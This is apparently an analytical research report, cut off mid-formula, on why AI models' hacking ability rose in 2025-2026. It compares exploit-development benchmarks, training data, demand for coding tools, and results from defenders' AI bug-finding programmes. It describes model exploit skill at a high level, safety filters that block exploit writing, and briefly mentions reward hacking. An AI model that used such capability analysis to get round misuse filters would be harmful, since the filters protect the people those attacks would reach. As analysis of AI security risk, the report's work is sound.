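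In May 2026, Lee and Brumley concluded in *ExploitBench* that publicly available models could not reliably get past V8's heap sandbox, a barrier inside the engine that limits the damage from a memory error. Mythos Preview had shown that a model could do it, and they expected public models to follow. About two months later, Opus 5 achieved full exploits in 24% of its runs with the sandbox enabled.

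If Anthropic's statement is true, Millidge's rule fails for this model, because its exploitation skill rose sharply without deliberate training on it. This doesn't prove that Mythos Preview improved in the same way, but it removes much of the reason to assume that it didn't.

#### A remaining gap in finishing exploits

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws in a program, but it was well behind at turning flaws into complete attacks. The Firefox results show more precisely where it fell behind, because they also include how often a model gained at least register control.

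| | Gained register control | Finished the exploit, of those | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 13% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 60% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 98% | 88.4% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it. If Opus 5 had gained register control as often as Mythos 5 but still turned that control into a full exploit at its own rate, it would have produced full exploits in 54% of attempts. If it had gained register control at its own rate but finished at Mythos 5's rate, it would have produced them in 86%. Almost all of the difference between the models therefore comes from the step between register control and a full exploit.

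Anthropic treats the middle stage of this test, register control, as vulnerability finding and concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities as Mythos 5. This seems mistaken, because the models receive the crashes at the start, so register control is an early part of exploitation. A model may also choose which of the supplied crashes to develop, so Mythos 5's 221 successes need not involve many different flaws.

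Only OSS-Fuzz measures discovery here, and it may be too easy to show a difference between the models. Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of targets, Mythos 5 on 80.0% and Opus 5 on 79.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports that the model scored on 78.7%. All four models are within four points of one another, so the remaining fifth of the targets may be too hard for any of them, or may be faulty. Mythos 5 could be better at discovery than Opus 5 in ways that this test cannot detect.

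Results on CyScenarioBench suggest that the gap extends beyond exploits to long operations, but AISI's results do not. The institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and judged it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, in findings that Anthropic reprints.

- On The Last Ones, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. With ten attempts each, this difference could easily be luck.
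- Doing Life is a similar range with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5.
- Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 never did, but it got further on average than Mythos 5.

The design of the ranges may explain why Opus 5 did so well on them. AISI fills them with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to find these and link them together, but needs much less of the precise memory control that ExploitBench and the Firefox test require. Nobody acts on the alarms in AISI's ranges either, whereas CyScenarioBench has monitoring that responds to the intruder. The CyScenarioBench subset also has only nine challenges,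 so a difference of a few points there means little.

### What else could explain Opus 5's gains

Even with "no deliberate training on security tasks", Opus 5 could have learned about security after pretraining from other models, from coding tasks that resemble security work, or from public text about the specific flaws used in the tests.

Anthropic trained both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 partly on text and code generated by other models, which it does not name. Opus 5 came out six weeks after Mythos 5 and more than three months after Mythos Preview, so one of the Mythos models could have generated some of its training material. Imitation can be very effective, and in *Cyber-Zero* the student model outperformed its teacher. If Opus 5 imitated a Mythos model that had been trained on attacks, some of its skill would come indirectly from deliberate security training, and Millidge's rule would still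 hold.

This may not explain much. A company that avoids security training would presumably also remove transcripts of attacks from its model-generated training data. Opus 5 would then have imitated a Mythos model mainly at ordinary work such as programming, and nobody has shown that this passes on skill at writing exploits. But Anthropic has not described filtering its data this way.

Programming and security also overlap. Removing every task labelled "security" from a set of programming environments still leaves many repairs of crashes and memory errors, which programmers may fix without calling them vulnerabilities. Even a general benchmark like Terminal Bench contains security tasks. So Opus 5 may have had a lot of practice at understanding memory errors through software engineering tasks. That practice would help explain gains in discovery and in the first stages of exploitation. It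 would explain full exploits less well, because a repair task ends when the crash stops.

Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, after many of the flaws it was tested on had been publicly fixed. Mozilla had fixed all the Firefox 147 flaws by early April. The V8 flaws date from after 2023, and their fixes were public when Lee and Brumley published their benchmark in May. If Opus 4.8's training data ended earlier, some of the difference between the two models could come from memorization.

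How much memory could help depends on the test. ExploitBench gives every model the repair, so having read it before is little advantage. Only remembering a published exploit or a detailed explanation would help, and V8 is a popular enough target for some to exist. In the Firefox test, the models receive the crashes but not the repairs, so remembering a repair could help them choose a promising flaw. Memory should help least on CyScenarioBench, because Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was smallest on that test, at 9.3 percentage points. This is consistent with memory having inflated some of the other results, but also with the simpler explanation that long operations are hard in a different way.

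Memory is unlikely to explain why Opus 5 is behind Mythos 5, though. Mythos 5 was released on 9 June, so its training data is probably not much more recent than Opus 5's. If anything, Opus 5's training data is more likely to include descriptions of these flaws.

### What Mythos 5's lead can tell us

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes Opus 5's weakness at attacks partly to the security training it did not get. That may be right, but it helps explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5 had such training, which Anthropic has not said. Perhaps the best hint that it did is the phrase "intentionally avoided", since people don't usually take care to avoid something that was never an option, but the phrase is about the Opus models.

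Model size is an obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic has not published parameter counts for Opus 5 (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*) or Mythos 5 (*Behold Mythos!*). It charges twice as much for the general version of Mythos 5 as for Opus 5, which suggests that Mythos 5 is larger, although prices also reflect demand and profit margins. Millidge guesses that Mythos Preview has 10 to 20 trillion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues compared general models of different sizes and found that larger models can be better at hacking without any difference in security training.

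Programming skill is a poor explanation for Mythos 5's lead in exploit development, because Opus 5 programs about as well. Anthropic reports that in a difficult test of low-level optimisation, Opus 5 made one program run up to 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. On a task of building a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the complex tests and Mythos 5 passed 85.3%. Mythos 5 must have some other advantage, which could come from its size, security training or another difference that Anthropic has not disclosed.

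The comparison limits how much deliberate training can explain. Mythos 5 produced 199 more Firefox exploits than Opus 4.8, while Opus 5, which had no deliberate security training, produced 109 more than Opus 4.8. That leaves 90, or 45% of the difference, for security training, size and every other cause combined. The same calculation leaves 25% on ExploitBench and 69% for top scores on OSS-Fuzz, though the OSS-Fuzz figure is based on only 13 targets. These limits hold only if Mythos 5 without any security training would have been at least as good as Opus 5, and if Opus 5 received no hidden security training through generated data or coding tasks.

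Mythos 5.1 continued the pattern, producing full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench and 245 of 250 on the Firefox test, and reaching the top OSS-Fuzz score on 17 targets. All three results are clear improvements over Mythos 5, while the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any score stayed level. We would expect this if Anthropic had begun to train for exploitation, but also if the model had improved generally, because a test that no longer separates models cannot show improvement in discovery. Anthropic describes the training only in general terms, as it did for Mythos 5, so we cannot tell from the results which explanation is right.

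### Training for security, and training against it

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in early 2026, is in some ways the opposite of Opus 5. OpenAI directly trained it to identify software vulnerabilities, yet Irregular judged its cyber ability to be materially similar to that of its predecessors. This suggests that deliberate training does not always produce a spike in ability.

The training may have been too limited to make much difference. Or it may have mainly improved the discovery of vulnerabilities, where earlier models were already strong and improvement is hard to measure, while most tests of attack skill depend on exploitation and long operations. GPT-5.3-Codex also showed no special advantage over other companies' models. Its time horizon in the Lyptus Research study was about the same as that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. We can't conclude that such training is useless, because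 nobody has tested a version of GPT-5.3-Codex without it. But a developer's announcement of security training is a poor guide to how well a model will hack. What a developer trains on, and how much, probably matters more than whether it intended to teach security skills.

Anthropic tried the reverse with Opus 4.7, released nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that the company tried to lower the model's hacking skill while improving its software engineering. The attempt bears directly on the idea that hacking is a by-product of programming. If the two rely on mostly the same skills, lowering one should damage the other, but if hacking depends on separate knowledge, a developer should be able to remove that knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

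The results show little sign of a large reduction. Anthropic found that, with safeguards off, Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 65.2% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and 78.8% for Opus 4.8. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets, a grade Opus 4.8 never reached.

Opus 4.7 was clearly weaker at exploitation than its successor, Opus 4.8. It averaged 3.66 points on ExploitBench in the runs with encouragement, compared with 5.45 for Opus 4.8. It gained at least register control in 35.2% of Firefox attempts, about half as often as Opus 4.8. The attempt to reduce its cyber capability may have caused this gap, or Opus 4.8 may simply have been the better model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, and Anthropic has published no results for one.

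External software that blocked requests had a much clearer effect than any change to the model's skill, although it left that skill intact. With Anthropic's strictest safeguards in that test, Opus 4.7's score on CyberGym fell from 73.1% to 7.1% and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%.

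## Commercial demand for coding tools

Anthropic wanted Opus 4.7 to be worse at hacking but better at programming, and better programming is something its customers pay for. Their money may also have made AI models better hackers, through a chain of four links:

1. Customers pay for coding agents.
2. AI companies buy code data, build environments and train their models for longer on software tasks.
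3. The models improve at programming.
4. Some of the skill and equipment also serves security.

There is good evidence for the start of this chain, but much less for the end.

### What customers pay for coding

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which plans, writes, tests and debugs software. Anthropic released a research preview in February 2025 and opened it to the public that May. Asplund estimates in *Anthropic's ChatGPT* that by July it was earning $400 million a year, about 8% of the company's revenue. In a February 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year, more than double the rate at the start of the year.

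Anthropic's figure is *run-rate revenue*, which, as Willison explains elsewhere, usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It shows the pace of sales at the time, not actual revenue over a year. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue that February was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18% of it. By May the total, which covers everything the company sells, had passed $47 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

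Coding's true share could be well above 18%, because other companies also pay by use to run their coding tools on Anthropic's models. It could also be lower, since people use Claude Code for other work. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, doesn't settle the question. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports total revenue for the first half of the year. Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) splits this $16.3 billion into $13.1 billion charged by use and $3.2 billion from subscriptions, with no separate figure for coding.

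According to the prospectus, users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. The second figure covers only the heaviest users, so a typical coding customer presumably spends much less.

### What AI companies buy

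Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them training environments. Contracts for these environments are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and one supplier estimates that training a model on it uses about $2,400 of computing power. Environments for coding and mathematics came first, and coding remains a major source of demand.

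Total spending is much less certain. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending on environments for coding and computer use at only tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would be $450 million, less than half of $1 billion. The two figures may measure different things, because a company can discuss a budget without spending it, and payments to outside suppliers exclude the cost of environments it builds itself.

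Customers can supply training material as well as money. According to Barber and Denain, companies such as Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, can turn user data into training tasks. A company with many programmers as customers therefore learns which tasks matter to them and where its model fails.

Competition for these customers also influences training. Asplund describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as trained specifically for coding and aimed at Anthropic's lead in that market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI. Programming is central to that plan, so Anthropic would have a reason to train models to program even if its customers mainly wanted something else.

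AI developers can also spend before revenue arrives. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026, and ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research* quotes one of them praising its focus on coding agents. Investors' expectations of future revenue may therefore matter as much as revenue to date.

### From spending to skill

Kourabi and Patel argue in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that major capability gains in the second half of 2025 came from using more computing power for reinforcement learning. This fits the experiments on small models, in which practice with automatic tests greatly improved programming. But AI companies have not published how much of any leading model's programming skill came from the training environments they bought.

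The link from programming to hacking rests on weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025) states it most clearly. Scores on the company's test of professional-level CTF challenges jumped with each of GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI built all three for programming and attributes the jumps to general progress that carried over to security. But it also advertised GPT-5.2-Codex for defensive security, and the announcement doesn't rule out security tasks in the training. The experiments on small models found little transfer, at least from narrow programming practice.

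A developer could turn a coding environment into a security environment by keeping most of it and replacing the tests with a check for a particular crash. The developer would already have the machinery to run thousands of attempts at once. It is mostly unknown whether companies reused their coding equipment this way for their general models, and Anthropic says it did not do so deliberately for Opus 5.

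Joshua Saxe, a security engineer at Meta, says in an undated talk, *The dam on AI security automation will break*, that the industry had paid for good coding data but hardly anyone was building training environments for security. At the time, AI agents did not yet work well for complete attacks. Saxe warned defenders not to rely on the side effects of progress in coding, which he expected to be too slow. If Anthropic's account of Opus 5 is right, those side effects went further than he expected.

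### Which demand came early enough

Some customers pay for security tools such as OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Claude Security, which search their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. Demand for these tools could increase AI models' hacking skill more directly than demand for coding tools, but it could not have caused gains that came before it.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
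| Late 2024 | AISI's faster trend begins | Cyber gain |
| February 2025 | Research preview of Claude Code | Coding demand |
| July 2025 | Claude Code earning about $400 million a year | Coding demand |
| August to November 2025 | OpenAI's CTF score rises from 27% to 76% | Cyber gain |
| February 2026 | Claude Code's run-rate above $2.5 billion | Coding demand |
| March 2026 | Research preview of Codex Security | Security demand |
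| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cyber gain |
| June 2026 | Full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber | Security demand |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two models solved Zero Energy | Cyber gain |

Revenue from Claude Code cannot have started the acceleration, because the product did not exist in late 2024. Other coding tools were already on sale, and companies may have been investing because they expected larger sales. But Barber and Denain trace the wave of reinforcement learning to o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Mathematics brings in little revenue, so companies must have chosen these problems at least partly because they were easy to check.

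Demand for coding tools came early enough to help explain both the gains of late 2025 and Mythos Preview. Codex Security was still months away in late 2025, and it appeared only a month before Mythos Preview, which a different company made. Revenue from Claude Security could have helped pay for Mythos Preview only if it was already substantial well before April 2026. These dates are stronger evidence against security revenue as a cause than against security ambitions, because a company can train a model for a market it hopes to enter.

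By mid-2026 security demand was affecting OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June. This figure measures usage, not revenue, and some open-source projects get free access. In June OpenAI also released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders, describing it as more capable and more permissive than GPT-5.5.

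| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding vulnerabilities and demonstrating them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym: developing exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The largest gain was in exploit development, even on the log-odds scale used earlier for the Firefox results, which allows for the limited room above a high score. On that scale, the gain on ExploitGym is about twice as large as either of the others. But GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses fewer requests, and exploit writing is the task a general model is most likely to refuse. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

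### When filters block paying customers

Coding demand can also discourage security training. A model that is better at hacking needs stricter filters against misuse, and these filters interrupt legitimate work. According to jcmunera's *Claude Opus 4.7 Drops with Built-In Cyber Safeguards*, Opus 4.7 was the first generally available Claude model with such automatic safeguards. The conflict grew with Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model but adds safeguards.

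When Fable 5's filters flag a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in his early testing the filters had sent routine defensive work, such as incident response, to the weaker model. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports complaints that the safeguards made the model less useful for programming as well as security.

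Opus 5 has looser filters than Fable 5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says it expects them to intervene about 85% less often, based on testing before the launch. The filters let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, but block it from writing exploits, penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), and looking for flaws in programs without their source code. Verified security customers can get a version with fewer restrictions.

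The effect on programming can be large. Mowshowitz notes that the filters' trigger rate on Frontier-Bench, which includes difficult software engineering tasks, fell from 42% to 5%, an 88% drop that was close to Anthropic's forecast. The filters on OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never triggered on that benchmark, so programmers tired of interruptions could switch to it.

This gives a company that depends on coding customers a reason to leave security training out of its general model. Anthropic links its filters to the model's capability to some extent, describing Opus 5's filters as "proportionally less restrictive" and the model as well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. It is still an inference that Anthropic avoided security training partly to loosen the filters. The company also has a safety reason to avoid such training, which would apply even if no customer complained.

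Leaving out training on hacking solves only part of the problem. Opus 5 still became much better at hacking, and Anthropic gave it stronger filters than Opus 4.8 had for a narrow range of security tasks. If hacking skill is largely a by-product of programming skill, each better coding model will bring back some of the same conflict.

### Money and checks

Demand can explain why AI companies direct their effort at programming, but a common-sense objection is that it can't explain why the effort succeeds. Companies already wanted cheaper programmers and safer software long before 2024, and would have paid well for both.

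Supporters of the demand explanation can reply that verifiability explains why training on a task works, but not who pays for thousands of tasks and the computing power to practise on them. In the earlier formula for the speed of progress, v × u, verifiability is v and demand helps determine u. Because the two are multiplied, raising one does little while the other is close to zero. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies choose tasks by "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

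Commercial demand can also lead suppliers to make tasks easier to check. Companies now want models that do office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. The real software is awkward for models to practise on, so suppliers build copies with programs that score the models' work. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging program Slack.

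Demand alone doesn't seem to explain progress, because the buyers of training environments evidently don't expect revenue and investment to bring gains where checking is poor. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking, meaning that a model can't easily pass the check without doing the task.

Exploit development also fits the prediction badly. Most security customers want to find and repair flaws, and OpenAI says that repair is now the bottleneck. Yet the clearest jump in spring 2026 was in exploitation, which Anthropic blocks for most customers of its general models. Penetration testers pay for it, but they are a much smaller market than programmers. Demand for coding tools could still have produced the jump indirectly, by making models better at programming, but that explanation depends on how much programming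 skill carries over to exploitation.

Programming allows a cleaner comparison between demand and automatic checking as explanations, because the same customers pay for both working code and good design. Automatic tests can check whether code works, but they are much worse at judging its design, as one researcher complained to Barber and Denain. If demand drives progress, both qualities should improve at about the same rate. If automatic checking drives it, models should improve faster at passing tests than at design.

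## Defenders' spending on AI bug finding

Governments and companies also pay to have AI find flaws before attackers do. This money pays for more searching with existing models, which finds more flaws but doesn't improve the models. It may also pay for environments, benchmarks and confirmed findings that make later models better. Only the second effect would help explain the growth in capability, but finding more flaws with the same model is easy to mistake for having a better one.

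### The programmes and their money

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA gave seven semifinal winners $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists the final prizes, along with credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that let the holder use each company's models for free up to a stated price.

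The AI companies then started programmes of their own. OpenAI offers credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) puts the project's credits at up to $100 million, and Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, mentions another $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

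| Date | Programme | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | AI Cyber Challenge, semifinal | $14 million in prizes |
| August 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge, final | $8.5 million in prizes, $1.4 million for putting the systems to use, $1.05 million in credits |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million in credits |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations |

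These sums add up to about $139 million, three-quarters of it from Glasswing. Two large efforts are missing from the table. Google runs its bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, in-house, so there is no prize or grant to count. Big Sleep reported its first real flaw in late 2024. OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes Codex Security and pays security researchers to help more than 30 open-source projects, but OpenAI gave no total in its June announcement.

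Credits are also worth less than they seem. "Up to $100 million" is a ceiling, and Epoch AI points out that the real price is unclear when the partners may not be paying. Still, Glasswing was on a new scale. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all the teams in the 2025 final together spent $82,000 on 1.9 million language model queries. If Glasswing's first 50 partners had shared the credits equally, each could have used $2 million worth, about 24 times what all the finalists spent together.

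### Why counts alone can't show a better model

Ignoring duplicates, the number of flaws that a search turns up is

confirmed flaws = runs × hit rate × share confirmed

A run is one attempt to find a flaw. The hit rate is the number of candidate flaws per run, and the share confirmed is the proportion of candidates that people later accept as real.

| | Runs | Hit rate | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
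| Original search | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Same model, ten times the runs | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Model with twice the hit rate, original number of runs | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |

If reviewers confirm half of the candidates from each search, the three searches produce 10, 100 and 20 real flaws. Someone who saw only these counts would conclude that the second search used the best model, although it used the same model as the first.

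Repeated runs often find the same flaw, so ten times as many runs find less than ten times as many different flaws. But repetition lets a weak model catch flaws it usually misses. If a model has a chance q of finding a particular flaw in one run, its chance of finding it at least once in N runs is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300.

There is some evidence that this happens. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, describes an experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow in which small models, run several times, found the same flaws as large ones. However, he did not measure false alarms, which also multiply with repeated runs. Repeated runs also can't help with a flaw that the model has no chance of finding.

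#### The spike of spring 2026

Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations reported, and found a steep rise when Mythos Preview came out. The total was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May.

The identity allows for May's figure without any improvement in the model. Organisations could have searched 3.62 times as much at the old hit rate, which is quite possible given their free credits and the publicity about the danger. The figure could equally have come from the same amount of searching at 3.62 times the old hit rate. Epoch AI therefore doesn't treat the spike as proof that the model became much better at finding bugs.

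The total rose by 50% from April to May, even though Glasswing's partners had the same version of Mythos Preview in both months. Delays may account for some of the rise, since partners got access only on 7 April and probably needed time to set up their searches, and vulnerability records appear some time after the discovery.

#### When reviewers set the count

Better models may also not raise the count of confirmed flaws. Anthropic's dashboard for open-source flaws (2026) lists 37,966 candidates by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009. If a better model had found twice as many candidates, the same reviewers would still have confirmed about 6,000 flaws. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human checking is the bottleneck.

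Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the share confirmed, 94.2%, includes duplicates and flaws that the software's maintainers decline to fix. The firms also reviewed the most serious candidates first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that, of the candidates the model had rated serious, reviewers found 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be both real and serious.

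VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, and reports only two that attackers are known to have used. So the flaws publicly credited to Anthropic account for almost none of the growth in the CVE catalogue. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and fixes it without disclosing it, the flaw doesn't appear in these figures.

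The number of repairs is an even weaker measure of the model's ability. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. The first figure came only six weeks after Glasswing began, and open-source maintainers are often volunteers with little time. Slow repairs are bad for security, but repairs could be slow even if a model were excellent at finding flaws.

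### Four conflicting reports

Some defenders saw a leap when they tried Mythos Preview, and others saw hardly any change.

| Case | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| curl | One low-severity flaw from five claims | Other AI tools had already searched the code |
| AISLE | All eight small or cheap models recognised one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds | The models received the right piece of code |
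| Mozilla | 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 148 | The two searches may have differed in effort |
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious | No comparison with another model |

#### curl

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), was unimpressed. The report on his project listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed one as a real vulnerability, three as false positives and one as an ordinary bug, whereas Epoch AI describes four as false positives. The report also described about twenty other bugs, almost none of which were false positives.

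Mythos Preview had a hard task in curl, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg says the first tools had easier bugs to find. A later tool that finds few bugs may therefore be as good as the earlier ones. The curl result shows that earlier systems were already strong, but not whether Mythos Preview was stronger.

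Later scans found more vulnerabilities in curl. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor Codex Security was finding anything more. AISLE, a company that sells AI bug finding, then sent him 29 reports. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that curl's team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE and presents this as a success for its system, but he doesn't say what any of the searches cost, so AISLE might have a better system or might just have searched for longer.

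In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five and classed 36 as "just a bug". Three others weren't bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

The confirmed share is therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug counts. The second figure is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, so Anthropic and its critics may disagree less about the quality of the findings than about what to call them. Curl had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. When a project changes that standard, its count changes even if the model and the budget stay the same.

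#### AISLE's small models

Fort argued in April that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". AISLE took vulnerabilities from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small or cheap models. All eight models, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one of eight models recovered the whole explanation of a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

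Isolating the relevant code for the models removes most of the search. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* notes that it is easier to tell a needle from a single straw than to find one in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the prompts contained hints. The OpenBSD prompt, for example, included an instruction to consider what happens when certain numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw.

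The essay also describes a test by Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning products. Semgrep gave open models and frontier models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files containing the two flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed out the function. Mythos Preview was therefore probably better than the older frontier models at discovery, at least for flaws of this kind.

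After a reader raised the problem, AISLE also tested whether its models could tell that the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed. It ran six models three times each on the original code and on the repaired version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18.

Suppose a scanner with these rates checks 10,000 functions, ten of which are flawed. It catches all ten but also raises 6,660 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 670 is correct. A real scan would probably do better, because most harmless code looks less suspicious than a recently patched function. Fort accepts that a model with this weakness would overwhelm maintainers with false alarms, and argues that the surrounding system must catch the errors.

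AISLE's follow-up is better evidence for its case. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that splits up a whole codebase and has cheap models check every part. It rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw without anyone pointing it to the function. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* puts the cost at under $100 and reports a repeat of the experiment on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but another run found it, as one would expect if each run has a modest chance of success. AISLE has not claimed the same success for the OpenBSD flaw.

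In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier flatly denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, which goes further than this evidence allows. He apparently advises AISLE, according to the essay. Anthropic has a commercial interest in Mythos being better, and its partners received free credits.

#### Mozilla and Cloudflare

Mozilla's result is the most striking on the other side. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. An earlier search of Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6 should have led to the removal of some of the easier flaws, making the later search harder. The tenfold rise in vulnerabilities found would be strong evidence of a better model if the two searches cost about the same, but Anthropic doesn't say how much Mozilla spent on either.

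Mozilla appears to have increased its effort generally. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. The earlier average was therefore below 29 a month. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April flaws, so other AI models or human researchers must have found the remaining 152, over five times the earlier monthly average. The count would have jumped that month even without Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total.

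Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. Spending more on searches can raise such a count, but Cloudflare's security team also judged the model's false positive rate to be better than that of human testers. Spending more doesn't improve this rate as easily, because running the same search ten times produces more false alarms along with more real flaws. The rate can still fall if the extra money pays for checking, for instance by having the model build an exploit for each candidate. Epoch AI thinks the ability to build exploits is part of the reason Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms.

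### What a fixed-budget comparison would need

To find out whether one model is better than another at finding flaws, a tester would have to keep everything else the same, including the budget. Both models should search the same original code, before anyone fixes the flaws either one finds. The flaws should be new or deliberately planted, so that neither model has seen them in training. The tester should run each search several times. The same reviewers should then judge all the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and count each flaw once.

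The budget should also include the reviewers' time, because a cheap model can create expensive work. The average cost of a confirmed flaw is

(r / h + k) / s

where r is the cost of a run, h the hit rate, k the cost of checking one candidate, and s the share confirmed. Take two imaginary models, with $50 as the cost of each check.

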